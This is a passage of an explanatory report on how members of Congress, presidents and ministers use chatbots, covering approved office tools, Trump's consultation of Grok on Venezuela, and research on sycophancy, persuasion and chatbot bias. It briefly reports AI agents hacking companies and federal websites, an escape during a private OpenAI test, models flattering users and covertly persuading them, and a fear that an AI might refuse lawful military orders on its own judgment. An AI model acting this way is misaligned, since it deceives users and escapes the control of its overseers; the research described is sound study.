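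Discussion can bring up further risks. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Representative Min's office, describes a gathering where one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. Another feared that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. A member using a chatbot to shorten a press release would be unlikely to think of this second risk.

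But two differences between heroin and AI weaken the comparison. Heroin's chemistry has not changed since 1990, so an old report on its effects is still useful, while a report on the chatbots of 2023 would badly mislead a legislator today. Congress also bans heroin almost completely, so it has little need to weigh the benefits, whereas most members want to keep some uses of AI. Prescription medicines are a closer comparison, but their regulators rely on clinical trials, which still supports Pallone's argument.

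The largest difference between heroin and a chatbot is that trying heroin is dangerous, while a member who tries a chatbot for an hour loses little more than the hour. The session may slightly harm the member's judgement, since the British experiment found that a short session with ChatGPT made people less worried but did not show that they were better informed. Pallone's comparison shows that a regulator can manage without personal use, but not that a regulator would learn nothing from it.

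A report can give a chatbot's error rate, but a reader may not realise how closely the wrong answers resemble the right ones, or how soon a busy person stops checking. Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives across Alabama. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post article from August 2026, he compared it to talking to an expert, but also said that you don't know whether the answers are completely correct. Someone who has listened to a fluent answer while driving knows how tempting it is to accept it without checking.

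Non-users also form impressions of AI, often from weak or old products. Kaine's email summariser is a poor guide to what a frontier model can do. Senator Jeff Merkley said that exchanging about three sentences with a voice assistant like Amazon's Alexa some years ago "freaked me out". Neither would have to become a regular user to benefit from an hour with a current model, which might make Kaine think AI more capable and Merkley either more or less afraid of it.

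### From a thesaurus to an app

Senator John Hickenlooper told Otterbein and colleagues that he used AI "for everything" and could not believe that any senator didn't. Representative Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House Education and Workforce Committee, said he used it every day. Neither answer specifies the tasks involved, which determine much of what a user learns.

In April 2026 more than a dozen Democratic senators gave NOTUS more detail about how they use AI. They most often used Claude, and much of their use was light. Chris Murphy uses it as a thesaurus. Angus King, an independent, used it on his phone during a hearing to look up wind and solar capacity before he questioned the energy secretary. Others used AI to plan family holidays. In the Post's interviews, Elizabeth Warren said she used ChatGPT to look up demographic information, and Representative Mike Flood had asked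 a chatbot where private equity firms were buying houses.

Such tasks would show a member little of the progress that regular use is supposed to reveal. King finds Claude very useful for data but is careful about its analysis. Trusting it more for data is risky because an invented figure looks just like a real one, whereas a senator can often spot a weak argument by reading it. Figures are easier to check afterwards, but King needed his within minutes.

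Adam Schiff and Brian Schatz used AI for harder tasks. Schiff drafted a living trust for himself and his wife, and Schatz analysed funding requests from the many non-profits that apply to his committee. Both tasks could teach a user something about risk, because a mistake in a trust may stay hidden for decades and a bad summary could deprive a charity of a grant. Schatz told NOTUS that people make mistakes too, but that AI is "wrong more often".

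Mark Kelly tried to use Claude to build his own apps. He said he had downloaded it partly because Republicans were using AI in their campaigns and he wanted to understand what it could do. NOTUS does not report whether he asked a chatbot for code and copied it into another program or gave an AI agent the whole job. An agent writes the code, runs it, reads the error messages, makes changes and tries again, perhaps dozens of times. Its user sees how long it can work alone, how it reacts to failure, and whether it does anything he did not ask for. He also has to decide which files and accounts it may open, and regulators face a similar decision on a larger scale.

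Some aides use AI more extensively than the members they work for. One Republican aide gave his own Claude account all his phone contacts and years of text messages, and had it compile a record of his dealings with reporters. Claude now updates the record after each conversation. The aide probably knows from experience how useful such a system is and how much private information it needs. He told the Post that he did not know all of Congress's rules on AI.

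Representative Don Beyer went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning, and says Claude is the chatbot he prefers. He both uses AI and knows how developers train models, which none of the others interviewed is reported to have studied. But he would not have learned about an escape during a private test at OpenAI from his degree or from using a chatbot.

### Whether use predicts a lawmaker's position

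Lawmakers who use AI do not seem to agree with each other about regulating it more than they agree with lawmakers who don't use it. The table compares eight of them and includes votes on a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year version in May 2025. The Senate removed the moratorium a few weeks later, with 99 senators voting against it (Jackson, 2025, *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence*) and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

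| Lawmaker | Use of AI | Technical training | Stated position, votes and bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank Pallone (Democrat, House) | Thinks he has never used it | None reported | Wants to rein in AI; voted against the budget bill with the moratorium |
| Mike Johnson (Republican, House) | In late 2025, thought he had never used it | None reported | Voted for the budget bill with the moratorium |
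| Roger Wicker (Republican, Senate) | None | None reported | Voted to remove the moratorium |
| Tommy Tuberville (Republican, Senate) | Asks ChatGPT questions while driving | None reported | Voted to remove the moratorium |
| Chris Murphy (Democrat, Senate) | Uses Claude to find words and phrases | None reported | Wants strict rules to protect children; voted to remove the moratorium |
| Brian Schatz (Democrat, Senate) | Has analysed grant requests with AI | None reported | Co-leads the CHATBOT Act; voted to remove the moratorium |
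| Mark Kelly (Democrat, Senate) | Has tried to build apps with Claude | Engineer and former astronaut | Voted to remove the moratorium |
| Don Beyer (Democrat, House) | Prefers Claude | Graduate study of machine learning | Wants a bipartisan AI law; voted against the budget bill with the moratorium |

Senators who use AI and senators who do not voted the same way, so the Senate vote does not show whether using AI made a difference. Jackson suggests the 99 senators may have had 99 different reasons. In the House, Pallone and Johnson voted on opposite sides, though apparently neither had ever used AI. But every Democrat who voted opposed the budget bill, which also changed taxes and health care, so the House vote mainly reflects party membership.

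Using AI has not stopped Senators Murphy and Schatz from wanting to regulate it. Murphy uses Claude and wants strict rules. He said that he saw the benefit of AI but was also "definitely afraid". Schatz uses AI for his committee work and, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026), is leading the CHATBOT Act with the Republican Ted Cruz. The bill would require AI companies to build family accounts through which parents could control how their children use chatbots. Pallone, who has not tried AI, also wants to rein it in.

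Using AI may still have some effect on lawmakers' views. In the British experiment, using ChatGPT reduced support for government limits on AI by about eight percentage points. If it had the same effect on senators, it would change the minds of about eight in a hundred. Nobody could detect a change that small from a few dozen interviews, especially when the reporters did not ask the same members before they started using AI.

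Age is another possible explanation for who uses AI and what they think of it, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular member uses it. Older members may be less likely to use AI on average, and most of the non-users Axios named were over 65. But Hickenlooper is 74, Beyer 76, Scott 79 and King 82, while Johnson is 54 and Beshear 48.

The effect of using AI is hard to separate from the effects of party and committee. NOTUS interviewed Democratic senators about their chatbot use in April, so those interviews cannot show whether Republicans who use AI think differently about it. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) describes Republican members disagreeing with one another about AI's effects on voters and children. Committees give members both a reason to use AI and a reason to regulate it. Schatz had grant requests to read because he sits on the Appropriations Committee,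 and Pallone's committee deals with technology companies whether or not he uses their products.

The answers also depend on the reporters' choices, since they interviewed members who were willing to talk and quoted the ones with something striking to say. The political mood may also have influenced the answers. In April, Senator Cory Booker was telling fellow Democrats that it would be "malpractice" to leave AI out of their communications. By September, when Axios published its article, there were calls for a slowdown. A Republican senator told Axios that some colleagues had a knee-jerk negative reaction to AI, partly because few of them used it. Polls also showed more voters turning against AI, which gives politicians who want to please those voters a reason to say they never use it.

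Beyer's case suggests that even unusual expertise has limited influence on a divided Congress. He told MeriTalk that Congress had made little progress on AI since its bipartisan task force, apart from the Take It Down Act, a law on intimate images shared without consent. He wanted both parties to write a bill together, without the current proposal to override state laws. He said that if Democrats won back the House, he would press the new speaker to do more on AI. The lawmakers who wrote Section 230 also understood their subject better than most of their colleagues, but hardly anyone opposed their bill.

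### Local officials and Ohio legislators

Surveys of other American politicians include more people, but they don't directly test the effect of using AI either. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

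Across both years, 54 percent of the officials surveyed did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI. (The study's summary gives 52 percent, compared with 30 percent who did feel informed.) That is perhaps reassuring, because officials who know they lack information can ask for it. But 57 percent also thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so many may have seen little reason to learn.

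Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023. It rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's effects up to 2100. Over the same period, the share expecting a positive effect fell from 37 to 22 percent, and the share expecting a negative one rose from 35 to 55 percent.

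This change went in the opposite direction from the one in the British experiment, though both results may be right. ChatGPT's release gave people a product to try, but it also led to many warnings in the news, and many officials who read them may never have tried the product. The main survey questions did not cover officials' own use, so Hatz and colleagues could not separate the effect of using AI from the effect of reading warnings. They accept that other events during the year might also have contributed to the change.

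Democrats and Republicans had fairly similar expectations about most of AI's effects but disagreed much more about policy, so a politician's support for regulation is a poor measure of how well she understands AI.

Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports on an anonymous March 2026 poll that asked Ohio's state legislators about their own use of AI. Most of the 40 who replied used AI in their work and thought it made them more efficient. One person (3 percent) thought people should avoid AI. The anonymity is useful because respondents didn't have to worry about what voters would think. But Ohio has 132 state legislators, and those who like AI may have been more likely to reply.

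Although these legislators used AI, about 38 percent were undecided about whether government should use it more. On regulation, 73 percent of Democrats wanted federal rules, 7 percent wanted state rules and 20 percent were undecided. Among Republicans, 28 percent wanted federal rules, 40 percent wanted state rules, 8 percent wanted none and 24 percent were undecided.

The percentages fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so one Democrat's changed answer would move the party's figure by almost 7 points. The parties were also closer than they first appear, because about 80 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans wanted some level of government to regulate AI and disagreed mostly about which one. Republicans control Ohio's legislature, which gives them an obvious reason to prefer state rules regardless of their experience with chatbots.

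### What the House and Senate let their offices use

Congress restricts which AI tools members and their staff may use for official work. The House banned the free version of ChatGPT in 2023 and Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. The House's cybersecurity office feared that Copilot would leak House data to unapproved cloud services, according to GZERO Media's *Congress keeps it old school*. In 2025, however, the House bought 6,000 Copilot licences, and about half were in use by August 2026. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reports that House staff may also use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

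In 2023 the Senate permitted some chatbots, but only for research or for work with non-sensitive data. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* explains that Senate administrators approved all three for official Senate data in March 2026. Under the memo quoted in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, each employee can have Copilot and a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The memo suggests using Copilot to edit documents, summarise information and prepare talking points.

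Claude was not on the Senate's list of approved tools, although Democratic senators told NOTUS the next month that it was the chatbot they used most often. Some may have used it through personal accounts or without entering official data. Neither chamber publishes such a list or explains how it approves tools, so outsiders cannot easily compare Congress's rules with those of federal agencies.

Approved tools can also give members a misleading impression of AI. According to the Senate's notice, Copilot does not search shared folders, email or internal drives on its own, so a senator who has used only this version has not seen an agent work through thousands of documents. The House's version of Copilot will not criticise politicians or parties, so a member might wrongly conclude that AI in general is bad at writing political attacks.

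There are good reasons for the restrictions. Congressional offices hold letters from constituents about their illnesses and debts, and some committees handle classified material. When reporters asked how Senate Intelligence Committee aides might use the new tools, the Democrats' spokesperson declined to answer, citing security, and the Republicans' did not immediately respond. An office could avoid much of the risk by letting members try an agent on a separate computer with invented letters and budgets, where its mistakes would harm nobody.

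Congress has also overseen its own use of AI poorly. House guidance forbids staff to put constituents' information into a chatbot, create deepfakes, or let AI make personnel decisions or finalise legislation. Most of the staff the Post interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had disciplined someone for breaking them. Congress relies largely on staff to report their colleagues or themselves. Officials may have kept some cases private, but widespread use of AI has evidently not led Congress to check that people follow its rules.

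Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has stricter rules. Her staff must take AI training, may not upload constituents' personal information, and may not use AI to produce final versions of speeches. The office does unannounced spot checks. Slotkin said she was unwilling to pretend her young staff wouldn't find new ways to use the technology. Nobody has published evidence on how well the checks work, but they give her a chance to catch staff who break the rules.

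Members who avoid AI still depend on staff who use it. Representative Cleo Fields does not use it, but his press secretary, Sydney Broome, says it saves her three or four hours a week. She uses Claude to find reporters' contact details and has decided for herself not to let it write anything in his name. Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that began with a garbled fragment and the words "Claude responded". Senator Roger Wicker does not use AI, but his committee writes the Senate's version of that bill, so his abstention does little to keep AI out of the process.

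Some people would rather improve Congress's expert staff than change its members' habits. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress, notes that civil servants in parliamentary systems develop more of the policy, whereas Congress has to write the laws itself. Its members and their staff are rarely at the forefront of science. He describes the support agencies that Congress created to fill this gap, including the former Office of Technology Assessment. Such an agency could run tests on frontier models that members don't have time to run, though members would still have to decide which of its warnings to act on.

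Staff also need time to learn. In AEI's *Can Congress Use AI*, a trainer describes showing congressional staff how the approved models answer the same question differently. Many had fallen behind because their calendars were full. One of the most common early uses was thinking up acronyms for bill titles. This kind of training probably helps staff work faster, but someone who can use a chatbot well may still not know what to ask its developer about safety tests.

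One Republican aide said his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write members' questions. This could help a member who knows little about the subject, since a chatbot can produce a list of sensible questions in seconds. But the companies that make the chatbots also testify before Congress, as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft did at a Senate committee in May 2025. An aide who used ChatGPT to prepare questions for Altman could give the same request to a rival company's chatbot to check whether ChatGPT had left anything out.

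## Presidents and ministers who consult chatbots

Presidents and prime ministers have far more staff than members of Congress, but several have asked chatbots for advice as well. The public usually learns about these conversations when a leader mentions one, an official describes one to a reporter, or a journalist obtains one under a freedom of information law. Most of the known requests are minor. The best-known exception came a few weeks before an American raid on Caracas, Venezuela.

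### Trump's questions to Grok

In December 2025 Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, met secretly with Donald Trump in the Oval Office, according to a TIME magazine account quoted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026). Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. American forces were then firing missiles at Venezuelan boats that Trump said carried drugs, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present said Grok described Maduro as repressive and deeply unpopular, and predicted that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. The next month Trump ordered the mission that seized Maduro. Celebrations followed, and officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

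The account of the conversation depends on one anonymous official. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) notes that TIME printed no response to it from the White House, Musk or his company. Trump has confirmed only that he uses AI. He told reporters so in September 2026, and when they asked how he used it, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that."

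Even if the account is accurate, Grok's success is very weak evidence of its reliability, because the question was easy. Most people who followed Venezuelan politics would have given the same answer. Suppose Trump had thought Grok equally likely to be a good or a mediocre forecaster, and that a good forecaster gets a question this easy right 95 percent of the time and a mediocre one 85 percent. By Bayes' rule, one correct answer should raise his confidence that Grok is good from 50 percent to about 53 percent. With a harder question, which a good forecaster would get right 80 percent of the time and a mediocre one only 40 percent, a correct answer would have raised it to 67 percent.

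The prediction was also too vague to be easily proved wrong. In a country of more than 25 million people, "many" could celebrate while most were frightened or angry. TIME's sentence about the celebrations gives no location, and a street party among Venezuelans in Florida would be weaker evidence for the prediction than one in Caracas. Trump asked questions for hours, but only one answer has become public, so nobody outside the room can know whether Grok also made bad predictions that afternoon.

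For a fair test, someone would have to write down many forecasts with their probabilities before the events, then check all of them, including the dull ones. The forecasts would also have to cover what a president most needs to know before a raid, such as how many soldiers might die and who would govern afterwards, which are hard to predict from the mood in the streets.

Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026) raises a question that TIME's account cannot settle, because it gives only the order of events. Trump was already attacking the boats when he asked Grok, and the armed forces are very unlikely to have planned a raid on a foreign capital in a few days. Grok's answer may have made Trump, who was already inclined to act, a little more comfortable about it, or it may have made no difference.

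Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026) reports that two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, have asked the White House to preserve Trump's exchanges with AI systems, which they say may count as official records. A full transcript would be better evidence of his judgement than the one answer that leaked, because it would show how he worded the question and whether he went on to ask what could go wrong.

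### Trump's statements on AI risk

On 14 September 2026 Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, also quotes his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He was responding to technology leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had asked for more government oversight after AI agents carried out a series of hacks. Two days earlier Amodei had published an essay warning that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

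Trump gave reasons, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them and saying that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. The companies' motives are open to question, since large firms sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. But Amodei's motives do not affect what a swarm of agents can do, and OpenAI's models had already attacked another company in July.

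Trump's government was more cautious than his posts. It had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump boasted that it had stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. On 27 September he had dinner with Amodei for more than two hours. The next day he told TIME (2026) that Amodei was very smart and "maybe different than I thought", but he also said that regulators can put a company out of business and that the United States was winning by a lot.

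On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord under which the companies will police themselves, with internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of the TIME profile says that there were six companies and that Trump and the executives called the document a "constitution". An official who attended told TIME that they left with an understanding of "no surprises if something happens".

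An external review can be a serious check or a formality, depending on who chooses the reviewers, whether they may publish their findings, and what happens when they find something bad. An agreement to avoid surprises is useful to a president, who would otherwise learn about an accident from the news. But it concerns what companies do after an accident, and oversight also includes setting limits before one.

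When aides showed Trump polling by Tony Fabrizio, his long-standing pollster, on the public's fears about AI, one of them told TIME that he "really just didn't seem to care". Raw Story's *'Hard to convince him to do anything'* (2026) adds that his use of Grok had made up his mind, which comes close to saying that his enthusiasm for a chatbot stopped him worrying about AI. The words it quotes from the aide do not support that. They describe a president who is used to causing outrage and waiting for everyone to come back to him, and they do not mention Grok.

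No source shows that using Grok caused Trump's policy on AI, and there are several reasons to doubt it. His administration's AI Action Plan warned against heavy regulation some months before the December meeting. Trump also has more ordinary motives. He told TIME that "we're making a lot of money with that industry", he worries about China, and he talks to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who thinks people exaggerate the dangers. Musk was also one of the technology leaders calling for more oversight in September, so if Grok's answers reflected its owner's opinions, those opinions had little effect on Trump's policy.

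Using Grok may still have lowered his concern a little, as using ChatGPT did in the British experiment, but nobody could detect that effect in one man who had so many other reasons for his view.

Trump does not seem to have learned much about AI accidents from his hours of using chatbots. When TIME asked him about OpenAI agents that had meddled with federal government websites, he answered, "Who breached it? They're not allowed to do that." He may have been speaking rhetorically, but if he had not heard about the incident, he needed an official to tell him.

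### Kristersson, Lee and Kyle

Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper Dagens Industri in 2025 that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat for a second opinion. For example, he asked what others had done and whether "we should think the complete opposite". Roselyne Min reports in *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* that critics said Swedes had elected Kristersson, not ChatGPT. Experts worried that he might rely on false information, and that sensitive material could end up on American servers and be used to train later models. His press secretary replied that nothing sensitive went into the chatbot and that it served as a sounding board.

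The complaint that nobody elected the chatbot is weak, because nobody elects a prime minister's advisers either. The worry about accuracy is stronger, though it applies unevenly to his two questions. An aide can look up what other countries have done. Asking for the opposite case is a good habit for a leader whose staff tend to agree with him, and a mistake in the reply does little harm if he treats it as an objection to consider. The risk is greater when a leader describes his own plan and asks the chatbot to assess it.

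In October 2026, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung drew criticism for publishing an answer from Google's Gemini that supported his position in a dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians objected to a president relying on a chatbot for legal and constitutional questions (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). His office said he had used it to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions.

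Na Kyung-won, an opposition member of parliament, then asked Gemini herself and received a warning that using the president's supervisory authority to justify the agencies' attendance could threaten their political neutrality. She accused Lee of wording his question to get the answer he wanted.

She may have been right, but the two answers do not prove it. Both could be correct, because Lee's office said he was checking the law, and an arrangement can be legal and still threaten an agency's neutrality. Chatbots also give different answers to the same question, as Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler noted in a Carnegie Endowment analysis that Han cites. To show that the wording made the difference, somebody would have to ask Gemini each politician's question many times and compare the results.

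The office's defence is also only partly convincing. Checking a legal fact is a reasonable use if someone then reads the statute, and Lee practised law before entering politics, so he could judge the answer better than most users. But he also published the answer to support an argument, where Gemini's apparent neutrality was part of its appeal. Publishing it, however, let a rival test it within days, which nobody can do with Trump's conversations.

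In 2025, the magazine New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. There were seven, according to *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that works in Germany and Switzerland. Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" meant, and why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The disclosure brought him criticism and some mockery. His department said ChatGPT did not replace the advice he routinely received from officials.

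The podcast question is harmless, though the minister's press office could have answered it. The question about businesses deserves more thought, because it presupposes that adoption is too slow, and OpenAI sells AI to businesses. An official might have replied that some firms had tried AI and found it unprofitable. A chatbot might have said so too, but the minister did not prompt it to.

Seven prompts are a small sample, and the British government has since rejected broader requests as "vexatious". In Germany, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told Die Zeit that he often uses chatbots, particularly Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives Claude his unsorted ideas, asks it to organize them and add two or three more, thinks about the result and repeats this four or five times. But when AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he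 had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. The ministry may count this as private use, but thinking about digital policy is most of a digital minister's job, so the distinction mainly serves to keep the prompts secret.

Without records, outsiders have to guess whether a chatbot influenced a decision. In April 2025 several observers noticed that the formula behind Trump's new tariffs matched the one that chatbots gave when asked how to fix trade deficits. The chatbots' answers included warnings that the formula was very simplistic. AlgorithmWatch cites this as a case of possible influence but admits that it can't be proved. An official in a hurry could also have thought of such a simple formula without a chatbot.

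### Chatbots that agree with the user

Na's accusation was about wording, but a chatbot may also respond to what it infers about the user's wishes. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when that makes its answers less accurate. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models and found that they approved of users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody.

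The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in all, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

That last result is the most worrying for leaders, because if people prefer an adviser who agrees with them, a president's good opinion of a chatbot is poor evidence of its quality. The result may apply less to policy questions, which usually have more facts to argue from than the quarrels between friends, partners and colleagues used in the experiments. Leaders may also be more used to flattery than the average participant, which could make them either better at discounting it or fonder of it.

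Trump's question about Venezuela cannot show whether Grok was flattering him. Maduro was unpopular, so an honest answer and a flattering one would have been much the same. A question whose honest answer Trump would not have liked would have been a better test.

Human advisers flatter too, but they sometimes contradict each other in front of the leader, as Kennedy's generals did over Soviet missiles. A leader alone with a chatbot has to ask for disagreement, as Kristersson says he does.

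### Persuasion, hidden and open

A chatbot that agrees too readily strengthens a leader's existing opinions, but one that argues well could change them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

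For a head of government, a more worrying possibility is a chatbot that covertly nudges its user for months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). Whenever a particular economic policy came up, a chatbot argued against the user's view of it without disclosing that it was doing so. After eight weeks this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

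This is fairly reassuring about hidden persuasion, although most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. A finance minister who asked about taxes every morning would give it many more chances to persuade her. The larger figure is a reason to worry about any long conversation in which a chatbot argues a case, including one a leader requested. A minister who asks for the strongest argument against her own bill may find it more convincing than she should because the chatbot argues well. She could ask for the strongest reply before changing her mind.

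A brief warning seems to help people resist political persuasion by chatbots. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with Americans. In one, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and in the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The researchers instructed the chatbot to change the participant's mind, usually by arguing against the view the person had just expressed. A randomly chosen part of each group first read a few sentences explaining that such systems can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side.

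The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 37 to 60. Without it, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, though that average is very uncertain. The combined reduction in points was only about 2, not the 4 that 48 percent of 8.4 would give, probably because the two calculations weight the experiments differently. Some of the movement would have happened without any argument, since people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, so the warning may have blocked more than half of the real persuasion.

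In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this gave them no clear extra protection. Neither version noticeably reduced people's trust in generative AI as a whole.

This result more directly supports teaching leaders about AI than most of the evidence on AI literacy does, because the researchers chose at random who was given the knowledge. People are also unlikely to pick up this knowledge by chatting, since users see a chatbot's answers but not the instructions that a company or researcher has given it. A minister could use a chatbot for years and never learn that it had been told to take a side.

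The warning made participants harder to persuade, but we can't tell whether it improved their judgment, because the topics had reasonable arguments on both sides and no correct answer. People who discount everything a chatbot produces will reject its good arguments along with the bad ones. Orchinik and Rand say that future work should try to make people more discerning rather than just more sceptical. Participants also talked to the chatbot straight after reading the warning. A minister who read it at a training session might not remember it months later, so it would make sense to print it at the top of any briefing that a chatbot helped to write.

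### Whether chatbots take sides on AI regulation

Leaders who oversee AI have a special problem when they consult chatbots, because chatbots are products of the industry they regulate. There is little research on whether chatbots are biased about AI policy, and the most relevant test is a small one by AlgorithmWatch. The user posed as a policy analyst preparing for a hearing in the German parliament and said that two politicians' offices had emailed for help. The chatbot had to draft a reply to each office, assessing whether the evidence favoured strong regulation of AI.

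One email, from the office of the Social Democrat Saskia Esken, raised the concern that without robust rules the biggest companies would entrench their power. The other, from the office of the Christian Democrat Friedrich Merz, raised the concern that sweeping rules would favour firms with large legal departments. Both asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty. The chatbot's reply to Esken concluded that the case for strong regulation was better supported, while its reply to Merz concluded the opposite. It stated medium confidence in both replies.

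The instructions partly explain this, because they told the chatbot to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, and each email made its sender's opinion plain. But the chatbot also had to say which position the evidence supported, and that does not depend on who asks. AlgorithmWatch says that switching names did not always have this effect and that the chatbot sometimes recognised that it was being asked to support a particular view. The group also campaigns for stricter control of AI, so a larger test by somebody else would be useful.

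This chatbot was biased towards the views of whoever was asking, not towards the industry. That would make ministers more confident in their existing position, whether they favour or oppose regulation.

In a second test, AlgorithmWatch asked the chatbot to rate an argument in favour of nuclear power from 0 to 1. The same words scored 0.78 when attributed to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, a university, and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The score was lower because the chatbot treated the foundation as an implausible source for the argument. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously if it had convinced an opponent. By the chatbot's logic, a warning about AI might be marked down because it came from the head of an AI company, though nobody seems to have tested that.

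Evidence that chatbots favour their own makers is also limited. Some of the 660 test prompts in *DarkBench* (Kran et al., 2025) check whether a model favours its developer's products, and several models did, but a model that does so would not necessarily oppose regulation. In July 2025 users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question, and his company changed Grok's instructions. Trump's meeting came five months later, and nobody has reported whether Musk's opinions influenced the answers Trump saw. A good test would ask several companies' chatbots about the same proposed law, once naming the chatbot's own maker as the company it would burden and once naming a rival.

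### One question, worded two ways

In a hypothetical example, a minister has to decide whether to support compulsory safety tests for frontier models. Before a meeting she asks a chatbot, "Voters keep telling me AI will take over the world. Isn't that exaggerated?" The chatbot first agrees that public debate often goes beyond the evidence. It then says that forecasts of catastrophe depend on disputed assumptions and recommends concentrating on present problems such as fraud.

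Her adviser asks the same chatbot, "Leading researchers warn that we could lose control of AI. Are we doing too little about it?" This answer begins by agreeing that the concern is serious, then mentions recent cases of AI agents breaking out of tests and recommends compulsory testing before release.

The two answers select different facts and give different advice, but every statement in both might be true. In that case, if the minister checks hers for mistakes, she will find none, and she will go into the meeting believing that she has looked into the matter. In their guidelines *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (AlgorithmWatch, June 2026), Helming and Marsh recommend a "swap test", in which the user repeats the request with a different stated concern or audience and checks whether the recommendation changes.

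Changing the wording once is not quite enough, because the answer might have changed even with the same wording. The adviser could put each version of the question to the chatbot ten times, starting a new conversation each time. If the chatbot advises against compulsory tests nine times with the minister's wording but only twice with the adviser's, the wording is probably responsible. If the figures are five and six, the chatbot has no stable recommendation. In either case, the minister should not treat its advice as an independent opinion.

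She could also ask another company's chatbot, but agreement between the two would be weaker confirmation than it seems. Helming and Marsh advise treating similar answers as "shared influence" rather than consensus, because chatbots tend to give the same standard recommendations when people word their questions alike.

A better question would help more than either check. "Exaggerated" is unclear until she says whose claim she means and how much worry would be too much. She could ask which dangerous abilities developers have found in their own tests, which of those findings the government would have learned about under the proposed law, and what the tests would cost. A chatbot with web access can help her find the published reports, and her officials can check them. She will have to ask the companies for any results they have not published.

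## Officials shown or told what AI can do, from the White House in 2023 to Claude Mythos in 2026

In 2023 Joe Biden saw demonstrations of chatbots, faked images and cloned voices before he signed an executive order on AI. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic told American officials about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Several of the officials who then warned about the model could not use it themselves.

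### Biden's demonstrations and the order of October 2023

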